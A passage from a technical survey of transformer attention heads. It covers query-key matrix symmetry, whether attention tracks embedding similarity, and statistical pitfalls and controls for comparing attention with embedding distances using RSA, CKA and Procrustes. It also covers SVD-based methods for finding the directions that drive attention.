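S contributes the same amount to the score in both directions, while T's contribution changes sign when the two tokens swap places. In the example, a's score of 3 for c is the sum of 1.5 from S and 1.5 from T. In the other direction, S contributes 1.5 and T contributes −1.5, so c's score for a is 0. T never contributes to a token's score for itself. The sum of the squared entries of M equals the sum for S plus the sum for T, so each part has a well-defined share of the total.

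O'Desky calculated these shares for all 9,512 heads of 14 decoder-only language models. The models ranged from Pythia 70M to Mistral Small 24B and included models from the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families. A random query-key matrix has an expected symmetric share of just over one half. In each model, between 76% and 99% of the trained heads exceeded this value, and some heads were almost entirely symmetric.

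A symmetric head doesn't necessarily favour similar tokens. For example, the score x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ is symmetric, but it equals 1 for a and c and 0 for a with itself. When two embeddings agree along an eigenvector of S, their score rises if the eigenvalue is positive and falls if it is negative.

In every head O'Desky examined, S had exactly as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. O'Desky proved that almost any choice of query and key matrices has this property if keys have at most half as many entries as embeddings. An identity for the unscaled score of a token with itself shows why:

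(Qx) · (Kx) = ¼ ‖(Q + K)x‖² − ¼ ‖(Q − K)x‖²

Each squared length is a sum of d squares, so the score contains d squares with a plus sign and d with a minus sign. Unless Q and K have a special relationship, these squares are independent and correspond to d positive and d negative eigenvalues. A typical head therefore has directions in which agreement between two embeddings lowers their score.

The positive and negative eigenvalues are equal in number but can differ in strength. The positive ones were stronger in 57.4% of the heads, the negative ones in 14.1%, and the two were nearly balanced in the remaining 28.5%. Positive eigenvalues were stronger in 78.7% of heads in OPT 6.7B but in 23.2% in the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model. These figures come from the weights alone, so they don't show whether the embeddings of real texts lie along the positive or the negative directions. O'Desky also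 left out normalisation, whose learned scales can change these percentages, and used the matrix for zero distance between tokens in models with RoPE.

O'Desky also summarised each matrix by a "profile" of four shares that add up to 1: the antisymmetric part, the portion of the symmetric part in which positive and negative eigenvalues offset each other, and any surplus of positive or of negative eigenvalues. In 13 of the 14 models (all except OPT 350M), the profiles clustered near those of rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix, like the one in the example, responds to a single query direction and a single key direction. But the trained matrices are far from rank one. Their participation ratio, a measure of effective rank that equals 1 for a rank-one matrix, had a median of 48.5 and was below 2 in fewer than 1% of heads. Random matrices also have profiles close to those of rank-one matrices,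 so the clustering isn't evidence that heads match only one pair of directions.

The training objective also affects how symmetric M is. Saponati and colleagues showed that during training, each pair of tokens adds a multiple of xᵢxⱼᵀ to M. A model that fills in missing words uses each token both as context and as a target, so the changes are roughly symmetric overall. A model that predicts the next token uses earlier tokens to predict later ones but never the reverse, which tends to produce a few columns with very large entries. As predicted, they found more symmetry in encoder-only models such as BERT and ModernBERT than in GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral models. The theory doesn't explain why O'Desky found more symmetry in decoder-only models than chance would produce. Findings about mutual attention in BERT may not carry over to decoder-only models.

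### Attention and similarity in trained models

Few published studies directly compare attention weights with embedding similarity. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here reports a layer-by-layer correlation between attention weights and the cosine similarity of embeddings in a large language model.

The closest test, *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024), used 2,001 images that each show a group of similar objects and one that differs from them. It measured how strongly patches on an object attended to objects of the same kind, to the other kind and to the background in 16 vision transformers. In most models, patches attended most to the same kind in the early layers, and attention to the other kind and the background increased in deeper layers.

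Pan and colleagues also decomposed M into pairs, each with a query direction and the key direction it matches. If the cosine between the two is 1, tokens attend to tokens like themselves. If it is 0, they attend to orthogonal ones, as a does in the example. The average cosine, weighted by singular values, was high in early layers and generally fell with depth, reaching 0 in the middle layers of some models. It rose again in the last layers of several models, including DINO, DeiT and SimMIM, which learns to reconstruct hidden patches. After fine-tuning on image classification, SimMIM followed the more common downward trend, which suggests that the training objective matters here too.

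This weighted average equals the sum of the eigenvalues of S divided by the sum of the singular values of M, so it is closely related to the balance of eigenvalues O'Desky measured in language models. Neither quantity depends on which directions the embeddings occupy. The experiment with images does use real attention weights, but belonging to the same kind of object is only a rough proxy for having similar embeddings.

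In language models, the most attended keys can be the most unusual ones. In *KeyDiff*, Park, Jones and colleagues (2025) plotted two heads of Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct for the first 64 tokens of one text. Keys that had low cosines with the other keys received more attention, whichever token was attending. They also prove that if the average key points away from a query and a particular key points towards it, that key can't be closely aligned with the average. If their cosines with the query are 0.5 for the key and −0.5 for the average, for example, their cosine with each other is at most 0.5.

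They also used this pattern to decide which keys to remove from memory. Discarding about a third of the keys, those most similar to the average, reduced accuracy by at most 1.5% on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. This suggests that the pattern is useful well beyond the two plotted heads. But similarity between keys differs from similarity between embeddings, and it is partly arbitrary, because doubling one pair of query entries throughout a head and halving the matching key entries leaves every score unchanged but can alter the cosines between keys.

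Many of the unusual keys belong to attention sinks. Su and colleagues report that the cosine between a sink's key and the average key is close to zero. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) shows a similar arrangement in the embeddings of Llama-AVSR, a speech recognition model. In layer 5, the embeddings of the three sink tokens in one example were closely aligned with one another and roughly orthogonal to those of all other tokens. The tokens that received the most attention therefore had very different embeddings from most of the tokens attending to them.

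The angle between the attention sink and other tokens can change with depth. *OrthoRank* (2025) compares tokens across the layers of five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After the sink appeared, its cosine similarity with other tokens increased from layer to layer, while its own embedding barely changed direction. Cosine similarity with the token at position 50 showed no consistent trend.

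*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) compares attention in BERT with the dot products between all pairs of output vectors from each head, using inputs of 128 tokens. In the middle layers, both attention and high dot products were concentrated among nearby tokens. In the last layers, attention went mainly to commas and full stops, whereas high dot products occurred mostly between tokens of the same sentence.

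This is probably because a head's output is a weighted sum of projected values, so two tokens with similar attention weights get similar outputs even if they give each other little weight. In the example with a, b and c, if the projected values equal the embeddings, the outputs for a and b have a cosine above 0.99, although a's weight on b is only 0.22. Tokens that attend to the same full stop could become similar in this way. The dot products also grow with vector length, and Halevi and colleagues didn't compare the attention weights with the embeddings that produced them.

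An earlier study, *Opening the Black Box* (Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues, 2023), did conclude that embedding similarity aligned with attention. Ballout and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on non-language tasks, including nested lists of operations such as taking a maximum or minimum. In layer 10, attention went mainly to the answers of the inner lists. In the last layer, the tokens needed for the final answer had large dot products with one another. The study based its conclusion on heatmaps of individual examples and gave no correlation coefficient. The heatmaps suggest that heavily attended tokens can resemble one another, as the sinks in Llama-AVSR do, but a token can attend to them without resembling them.

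## How can attention patterns and embedding distances be compared fairly?

A plain correlation between attention weights and embedding distances can mislead, because both usually depend on how far apart two tokens are in the text. If a head attends mostly to recent tokens and neighbouring words have similar embeddings, its attention weights will correlate with embedding distances even if the head doesn't respond to similarity at all. The standard comparison tools don't remove this effect, and most were designed for two sets of embeddings, not for an attention matrix.

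### How the two matrices differ

The distance between two tokens is the same in both directions, but the attention weights between them can differ. In a model without a causal mask, such as BERT, a distance can therefore at most match the average of the pair's two weights, (αᵢⱼ + αⱼᵢ) / 2. A causal mask leaves only the weight from the later token to the earlier one, so the comparison uses the lower triangle of the attention matrix and the corresponding distances.

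Distances also have no counterpart to the rule that each row of weights sums to 1. Under a causal mask, this rule makes the average weight in row i equal to 1/i, which is 0.5 in row 2 and 0.01 in row 100. If the embeddings near the start of a text happen to lie closer together than later ones, pooling all rows produces a correlation from this alone. Comparing weights only within a row avoids the problem. Logarithms offer another way, because

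ln αᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − ln Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

and the last term is the same throughout row i. Subtracting the row's mean from the logarithms removes that term and leaves the differences between the attention scores.

### Four comparison tools

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares two lists of pairwise values:

1. Compute the distance between the embeddings of every pair of tokens. For n tokens, this gives n(n − 1)/2 values.
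2. List the attention weights for the same pairs.
3. Correlate the two lists, usually by rank.
4. Shuffle the token labels of one matrix, moving rows and columns together, and compute the correlation again. Repeat this K times.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real order) / (K + 1)

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applies this formula to many similarity scores. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005. The shuffle has to move whole tokens because pairs that share a token aren't independent. In a text of 100 tokens, each token appears in 99 of the 4,950 pairs.

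Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) takes two tables, X and Y, with one row per token. After subtracting each column's mean, the score is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number results from computing all dot products between tokens in each table, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and taking the cosine between the two lists of dot products. CKA is also closely related to RSA, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Centered Kernel Distance*. The squared distance between tokens i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Subtracting row and column means (and adding back the overall mean) cancels the first two terms and leaves −2Kᵢⱼ, so CKA is a cosine between two centred matrices of squared distances.

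A symmetrised attention matrix can replace L, but the score can then fall outside the range 0 to 1. For example, if two tokens in an unmasked model attend only to each other, their centred attention matrix is the exact negative of a similarity matrix, so the score is −1 for any two different embeddings.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how closely a rotation or reflection can bring one set of points onto another. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, give it for centred tables as

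‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖∗

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the singular values. If both tables are first scaled to length 1, the result runs from 0 to 2. Since the method moves points, it requires coordinates. An attention matrix can supply them only if each token's row of weights serves as its vector, and this changes the question. The comparison then measures whether tokens that distribute their attention alike have similar embeddings, not whether a token attends to those near it. The same is true of CKA with attention rows as vectors.

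Nearest-neighbour overlap works on rankings, so the k tokens that receive the most attention can replace one of the two sets of neighbours. A causal mask raises the overlap expected by chance because early tokens have few candidates. In a text of 101 tokens with k = 5, the expected overlap is 0.05 without a mask. With a mask, it averages about 0.20 over rows 2 to 101 and is always 1 in rows 2 to 6.

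| Tool | Input | Changes that don't affect the result | Can it take an attention matrix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances and ranks | One value per pair of tokens | Shifts, rotations, uniform scaling | Yes, using one value per pair |
| Linear CKA | Two tables or two similarity matrices | Shifts, rotations, uniform scaling | Only symmetrised, or with rows as vectors |
| Procrustes distance | Two tables of coordinates | Shifts, rotations; scaling if normalised first | Only with rows as vectors |
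| Neighbour overlap | A ranking of tokens for each token | Anything that preserves each token's k nearest neighbours | Yes, with the most attended tokens as neighbours |

### Four tokens and a misleading correlation

In a hypothetical text of four tokens, cosines and attention weights depend only on how far apart two tokens are in the text. At distances of 1, 2 and 3, the cosines are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Each token's weight on itself is whatever remains, which is 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 for tokens 1 to 4.

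| Text distance | Pairs | Cosine | Weight | Cosine minus best straight line | Weight minus best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Over the six pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and attention weight is 0.998, and the rank correlation is exactly 1. But all pairs at the same text distance have the same cosine similarity and the same attention weight, so text distance explains all the variation in both.

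The permutation test doesn't detect this problem. Of the 24 possible orders of four tokens, only the original and its reverse give a correlation this high, so p is 2/24, or 0.083. With eight tokens and the same steady decline, p would be 2/40,320. Shuffling the tokens removes the effect of text distance along with everything else, so a small p-value shows only that the two matrices have something in common, which may be word order.

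A common statistical correction makes the problem worse. It fits a straight line to each quantity as a function of distance and correlates the residuals. Here the correlation is exactly 1, as the last two columns of the table show, because both quantities fall along a curve and subtracting a straight line leaves the same bend in each.

### Which controls follow from this?

Controlling for text distance therefore requires a separate mean for each distance. For all pairs one token apart, we subtract the average cosine from each cosine and the average attention weight from each weight, then repeat this for every other distance. In the example, all the remainders are zero. In real data, a positive correlation between the cosine and weight remainders would show that a head gives more weight to similar tokens among those equally far away.

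The permutation test can be repaired similarly, by pairing the attention matrix of one prompt with the embeddings of another prompt of the same length instead of shuffling tokens. Swapping prompts preserves every effect of position and distance and removes only the link that comes from content. If other prompts followed the same pattern as the four-token text, every swap would give 0.998 again, and p would be 1.

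The comparison should also exclude self-weights, the attention each token gives to itself. A token's cosine with itself is always 1, so a head with large self-weights will seem to follow similarity. Xiong and colleagues describe the same bias in CKA, where pairs that match an input with itself push the estimate upwards.

Sinks have the opposite effect when their embeddings are unlike all others, as in Llama-AVSR, because the largest weights then go to the most distant token. A fair comparison removes the sink and the self-weight, then divides the remaining weights in each row by their sum. Because softmax preserves the ratios between weights, this gives exactly the weights the head would have assigned if the remaining tokens had been the only ones available.

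Cosines also depend on any component that all embeddings share. The vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a cosine of −1, but adding a third entry of 10 to both raises it to 0.98. Subtracting the mean embedding restores the value of −1 and leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. The sink has to be removed before this step because its large entries can distort the mean. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports entries of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If one token in a text of 100 has such an entry, it shifts that entry's mean by 80. Subtracting the mean then gives all the other tokens an entry near −80, which makes them look alike.

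Combining data from several layers or models can create a correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose one layer has cosines around 0.2 and gives each non-sink token a weight of about 0.05, while another has cosines around 0.9 and non-sink weights of about 0.01. The combined data show a strong negative correlation even if cosine and weight are unrelated within each layer. The comparison should therefore stay within one layer of one model. It should also use the embeddings from which the layer computed its attention weights, not the layer's output embeddings.

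Some researchers train a predictor of attention weights instead of computing a correlation. They then have to keep all rows of a prompt together, either in the training data or in the test data. Otherwise the predictor can be tested on pairs whose tokens it has already seen in other pairs. Gröger and colleagues similarly warn that permutation tests need restricted shuffles when samples come in groups.

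The last control is an untrained copy of the model. Its scores are typically close to zero, so each token attends almost evenly to itself and all earlier tokens. If the projected values are independent vectors of equal length, the outputs of such a head for tokens i and j, with i before j, have a cosine of

√(i / j)

Suppose each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and the value vectors are independent with mean zero and equal variance. In high dimensions, the cosine similarity between the attention outputs at positions i and j, with i < j, is then about √(i/j). This is 0.99 for tokens 50 and 51, and 0.71 for tokens 50 and 100, so the causal mask alone makes nearby tokens more alike. In BLOOM models, ALiBi also gives nearby tokens larger weights before any training, so an untrained model can show a correlation between attention and similarity.

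Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, show how much this baseline can matter. They compared embeddings across language models at the last token of reasoning problems. Linear CKA averaged 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between randomly initialised ones, so a high CKA is not in itself evidence of learning.

### What can the similarity measures detect?

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 similarity measures on cases with a known answer. The benchmark covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests check whether models with less similar embeddings also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can group models by how they were trained, for example on correct or random labels. The sixth checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

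The measures give uneven results for BERT on movie-review sentiment, using the token that feeds the classifier. The first, second and last rows are rank correlations. The other rows score how well a measure separates the groups, with 1 for perfect separation. Jaccard similarity measures neighbour overlap by dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both sets.

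| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Random labels in training | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Reliance on shortcut features | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

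None of these four measures had a statistically significant correlation with differences in accuracy, yet all of them ordered BERT's layers almost perfectly. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, while RSA didn't stand out. Preprocessing also mattered. On the random-label test, Procrustes reached 0.86 without scaling the tables to length 1 and 0.49 with scaling.

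CKA's first-place ranking for language comes from comparisons between embeddings. Klabunde and colleagues used final-layer representations of whole inputs (except in the layer test) from models fine-tuned for classification. They didn't test any measure on attention matrices, so the ranking doesn't show which measure is best for comparing attention patterns with embedding distances.

Balogh and Jelasity tried a stricter form of layer matching. They trained ten copies each of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-Ti, a small vision transformer, from different random starts, then looked for each layer's most similar layer in another copy. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 96% of the time in ResNet-18 but only 35% in ViT-Ti. With Procrustes distance, the rates were 19% and 18%. A functional alternative, which trains a small connecting layer to make half of one network work with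 half of another, failed even within a single network. In ViT-Ti, it rated a layer as most similar to itself only 24% of the time.

### When does CKA go wrong?

A single long vector can dominate the CKA score. Suppose two layers share the long first vector from the earlier 1,024-token example, and their other 1,023 vectors have unit length and are at right angles to it. CKA between the layers stays above 0.98 however those other vectors are arranged. Removing the first token prevents this, but centring doesn't. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) instead removes the five vector entries with the highest variance before computing CKA in language models.

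Embedding width can also inflate CKA, though this is less obvious. Gröger and colleagues show that CKA between unrelated embeddings has a positive baseline that grows with d/n, where d is the number of vector entries and n the number of samples. For independent vectors that spread evenly in all directions, the baseline is roughly d / (n + d), so unrelated embeddings with 4,096 entries would score about 0.8 over 1,024 tokens. Real embeddings use fewer directions, which lowers the figure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares predicted baselines with the average CKA after shuffling and reports median errors of less than 0.1%.

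To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the samples and find the threshold τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where s is the original score and 1 is the highest possible value. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA between the two kinds of model rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced this to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Much of the apparent growth in overall similarity thus came from larger models being wider and having more layers to choose from, while the agreement on which inputs are neighbours was real.

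The number of layers matters because the original comparison reported only the best-matching pair of layers, and having more pairs raises the best score expected by chance. Searching for the attention head that best follows embedding distance has the same flaw. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, about 51 of the 1,024 heads would pass a 5% test by chance. The remedy is to apply each shuffle to all heads at once, record the highest score, and compare the highest unshuffled score with these maxima.

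CKA can also be too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a widely used version, which corrects for a limited number of inputs, underestimates similarity when researchers record only some of a network's units. If two perfectly aligned representations each use 300 directions equally and a study samples 200 units from each, the paper's approximation gives a score of 0.40. This mostly concerns brain recordings, since every vector entry of an open language model is available, but it also affects anyone who keeps only a sample of entries to save memory.

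Xiong and colleagues prove that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, so no correction can remove the bias completely. They propose the centered kernel distance, which adds up the squared differences between two centered similarity matrices instead of taking their cosine, as CKA does. Its square has an unbiased estimator, and the bound on the estimator's error doesn't worsen as the inputs become more complex. Unlike CKA, the distance changes when one set of embeddings is scaled up.

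We can't tell from CKA alone, even when it is accurate, whether two models do the same thing with their inputs. In Usama and Chang's study, pairs of models that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). They used the uncorrected formula on at most 800 problems, so the width effect may have raised both numbers.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that the choice of measure matters less than such failures suggest. They prove that if two networks solve a hard enough task with no unnecessary units, and a linear map plus a shift relates them at two adjacent layers, then their individual units must also match, apart from scaling. Loose and strict comparisons would then give the same result. The proof covers feedforward networks in which the task uses every unit. Large language models may not meet that condition, and the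 theorem concerns two networks on the same task, not attention and embeddings within one network.

### An early comparison of heads and embeddings

In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) applied the same kinds of measure to attention and to embeddings. They ran versions of ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet on sentences from the Penn Treebank. For the embeddings, they computed CKA and related scores between all pairs of layers. For attention, they matched each head with the most similar head in another layer. They also built a table of attention weights for each layer, with one row per pair of words and one column per head, which CKA can take as input.

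The attention results mostly agreed with the embedding results but were harder to interpret. In both, layers of the same model or model family resembled each other, and fine-tuning changed the top layers most. Adjacent layers had clearly similar embeddings, but this pattern was often hard to see in the attention weights because all layers of a model were strongly similar to one another. Even untrained models had more similar embeddings within a family than across families.

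Wu and colleagues compared embeddings between models, did the same for attention, and then checked whether the two sets of results had the same pattern. Finding the same pattern is a much weaker result than showing that tokens attend to others with nearby embeddings, because two models could have similar embeddings and similar heads even if every head attended to tokens with distant embeddings.

### Two-dimensional pictures

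A plot of embeddings can misrepresent the distances between them. PCA (principal component analysis) projects the points onto the directions in which they vary most. This projection can shrink distances but never increases them, so points are at least as far apart in the full space as on the plot, and points that coincide on the plot may be far apart. If the two plotted directions account for 10% of the variance, the plot omits 90% of the average squared distance between points.

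Even a plot that captures a high percentage of the variance can hide distances between tokens. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing*, models with very large activations in their middle layers need only one or two directions to account for 50 to 90% of the variance there, while models whose activations grow gradually need hundreds. In the example with one vector of length 100, a plot would show that token far from the other 1,023, which would appear as a single dot even though they are all 1.41 apart if their vectors are at right angles.

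The ICLR blog post on GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B warns that a few long vectors can hide the structure among the others. One option it gives is to scale every vector to length 1, which shows directions but discards lengths. It also runs PCA without subtracting the mean, to keep the origin in place. When embeddings share a large common component, the first axis of such a plot mostly shows that component instead of differences between tokens.

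UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) builds a graph of near neighbours and arranges it on a plane. It can separate clusters that overlap in a PCA plot, but the result depends on settings such as the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between plotted points. Distances on the plot have no fixed relation to distances in the full space, so they shouldn't be used to test for a correlation with attention weights.

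Drawing attention as lines between token embeddings can confound similarity with distance in the text. If the embeddings form a curve that follows the order of the text, any head that favours recent tokens will produce short lines, whether or not it responds to similarity.

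## Which directions in the embeddings decide where a head attends?

A head's attention depends on a limited set of pairs of directions in the embeddings. In each pair, one direction applies to the attending token and the other to the attended token. The query-key matrix determines these pairs, so distances between whole embeddings can predict attention poorly. The matrix alone doesn't show what the directions mean, so researchers need real text to find out which tokens lie along each one.

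### Pairs of directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the query-key matrix M as a sum:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

All the vectors have length 1. The query directions u₁, u₂, … are at right angles to one another, and so are the key directions v₁, v₂, …, but uₖ and vₖ can form any angle. The singular values σₖ run from largest to smallest. A head whose keys have 64 entries has at most 64 pairs. With this sum in place of M, the bilinear form for the score becomes

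sᵢⱼ = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(xⱼ · vₖ) / √d

Each pair of directions uₖ and vₖ adds a contribution that is large and positive when the attending token's embedding extends far along uₖ and the attended token's extends far along vₖ. The contribution is also positive if both extend the opposite way, and negative if only one does.

Suppose a head has two pairs in a three-dimensional space. The first has a singular value of 4, with u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₁ = (0, 1, 0). The second has a singular value of 2, with u₂ and v₂ both equal to (0, 0, 1). The attending token has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6), so it extends 0.8 along u₁ and 0.6 along u₂. Without scaling, its scores and weights for four tokens are:

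| Attended embedding | Cosine with attending token | From pair 1 | From pair 2 | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.79 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.6), the token itself | 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

The first pair of directions links tokens that differ, because the two directions are at right angles, and the second pair links tokens that are similar. The first pair is stronger, so the token with a cosine of 0 gets most of the attention and a token with a cosine of 0.8 gets almost none.

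### Position and context

Some directions depend on where a token stands in the text, whatever the text is about. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, isolated them by averaging. They ran 6,400 text samples through each model and wrote the embedding at position t of text c as

x = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + remainder

Here μ is the average of all embeddings in a layer. The position part, pos(t), is the average embedding at position t, minus μ. The context part, ctx(c), is the average embedding in text c, minus μ.

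In GPT-2, the position part had an estimated rank of about 11 in a 768-dimensional space. It followed a smooth curve, often a spiral, from the start of the text to the end. The context parts clustered by document, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44 within clusters and 0.10 between them.

The size of the position part differed greatly between models. The table gives averages over layers for the OpenWebText dataset. "Size" is the largest singular value of the position parts divided by the largest singular value of all embeddings after subtracting μ.

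| Model | How position enters | Size of position part | Cosine between position and context parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors added at the input | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Learned vectors added at the input | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi, inside attention | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE, inside attention | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Song and Zhong give a cosine of about 0.1 for random directions. The two parts are therefore nearly orthogonal in GPT-2 and BERT, but in BLOOM and Llama 2 they are on average no closer to orthogonal than random directions are.

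This split helps explain heads that follow position. Let p be the position part of an embedding and c everything else. The score is the sum of four products: position with position, position with content, content with position, and content with content. In many GPT-2 heads, the large off-diagonal entries of M fall within about 20 position directions once M is rotated to line up with them. The rest of M is mostly diagonal. If the diagonal entries are all equal and p and c occupy orthogonal directions, the two mixed products are zero, and the head adds a comparison of positions to a comparison of content.

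Local attention can arise because the position curve is smooth. Neighbouring positions have similar position parts, so the position-with-position product changes gradually along the text. If the product peaks at the attending token itself, the tokens just before it also score highly. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, this product peaked at the token's own position for over 80% of positions. The explanation is much less convincing for Llama 2, where the position part is small and RoPE can produce positional attention without it.

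### Comparing matching and non-matching keys

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that a person has chosen and look for the directions that carry it. They work with queries and keys instead of embeddings, but any direction w among the queries corresponds to the direction Qᵀw in the embeddings. The method has four steps:

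1. Choose a property, such as belonging to the category that a prompt asks about.
2. For each query q, collect keys that match it on this property and keys that don't, keeping everything else as equal as possible.
3. Average the matrix qkᵀ over the matching keys, do the same for the non-matching keys, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Apply the SVD to the difference. The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of their squared total is the estimated rank, and the corresponding singular vectors are the directions in query space and key space.

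Suppose the property is a single entry that is either 1 or −1 in each query and key. The product of the two entries is 1 for matching keys and −1 for non-matching keys, so the two groups differ by 2. Any other property has the same average product in both groups, so it cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other.

To test the method on a task with a known answer, Lee and colleagues trained a single head to find one of 16 items. Each item carried two hidden variables, each a list of 1s and −1s, and a selector carried the correct item's two variables in a different encoding. The method recovered the right rank for both variables when the two together had fewer entries than a key. When they had more, the head packed both variables into too few dimensions (superposition), and the estimates became unreliable.

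They also swapped the coordinates of two keys along the recovered directions. Swapping both variables moved all the attention from the original item to the other. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect.

One study first examined heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category, such as the fruits in a mixed list. It used 2,000 prompts to obtain one pair of directions for each of five categories: fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. Queries for a category lined up with the keys of its members. Swapping keys within the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved attention between categories far more than swapping them within a random one. Some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also use other directions.

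The estimated rank of 1 for each category is weaker evidence than it appears. All the queries for a category have the same target. If they vary independently of the keys, the average of qkᵀ is the average query times the transpose of the average key. The difference between the two averages then has rank 1 no matter how many dimensions the category occupies in the model.

A second experiment used prompts that described nine objects in nine labelled boxes and included a question about which box held one of them. A head can find the right box by the order in which the objects appeared or by the object's name. The set of directions for order usually had rank 2 or 3, and the set for the name had rank 9 or 10. Swapping either set moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The experiments with Qwen3-4B Instruct used the same design.

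The recovered directions also split each score into three parts that add up exactly to the score. The first part comes from projecting the query onto the order directions, the second from projecting what remains onto the name directions, and the third, which is unexplained, from the rest of the query. If the two sets of directions overlap, the split depends on which set comes first, because the shared portion counts towards that set. In the example that Lee and colleagues plot, part of each score remains unexplained.

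Since a person chooses the property, the method can't discover one that nobody thought to test. The chosen property may also differ from the unit the model uses. In the toy task, the researchers treated each hidden variable as a single property, but the head split each variable into its separate entries when the head had enough dimensions.

### A few pairs for each score

The SVD can be computed without first choosing a property to look for, and often only a few of its pairs of singular vectors contribute much to a given score. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) calculated how much each of the 64 pairs contributed to individual scores in GPT-2 small. They added a constant entry of 1 to every embedding so that M could include the model's bias terms.

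Their rule defines noise as the largest set of contributions that sum to zero or less. If the contributions are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the last four are noise, because they sum to −0.5 and adding the 3 would make the sum positive. The signal is the remaining 6 and 3, whose sum of 9 is close to the full score of 8.5.

They applied it to 256 unfinished sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They considered only cases in which a head gave more than half its attention to a single token other than the first. The signal typically had 20 or fewer pairs, and often just two or three. The number of pairs was also small for unrelated text from a general corpus.

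The number of pairs each head used matched its known function. A head in layer 4 that attends to the previous token relied mostly on one pair. A head in layer 8 that helps the model avoid repeating "John" consistently used about six. A head in layer 3 that detects repeated tokens used a wide range of pairs, as expected if it has to compare tokens along every available direction.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, extended this approach with a method called ACC++. It traces a circuit, meaning the set of model parts and connections that produce a result, for a single prompt:

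1. Choose a head and two tokens with a high attention weight between them.
2. Split the attending token's embedding into the outputs that earlier heads and MLPs added to the residual stream, plus the initial embedding.
3. Project each output onto each query direction uₖ. Every combination of a model part and a direction is one candidate signal. For the attended side, use the key directions vₖ.
4. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight after the softmax, and remove the most important ones until the weight falls below a threshold.
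5. Repeat for the heads that supplied the removed signals.

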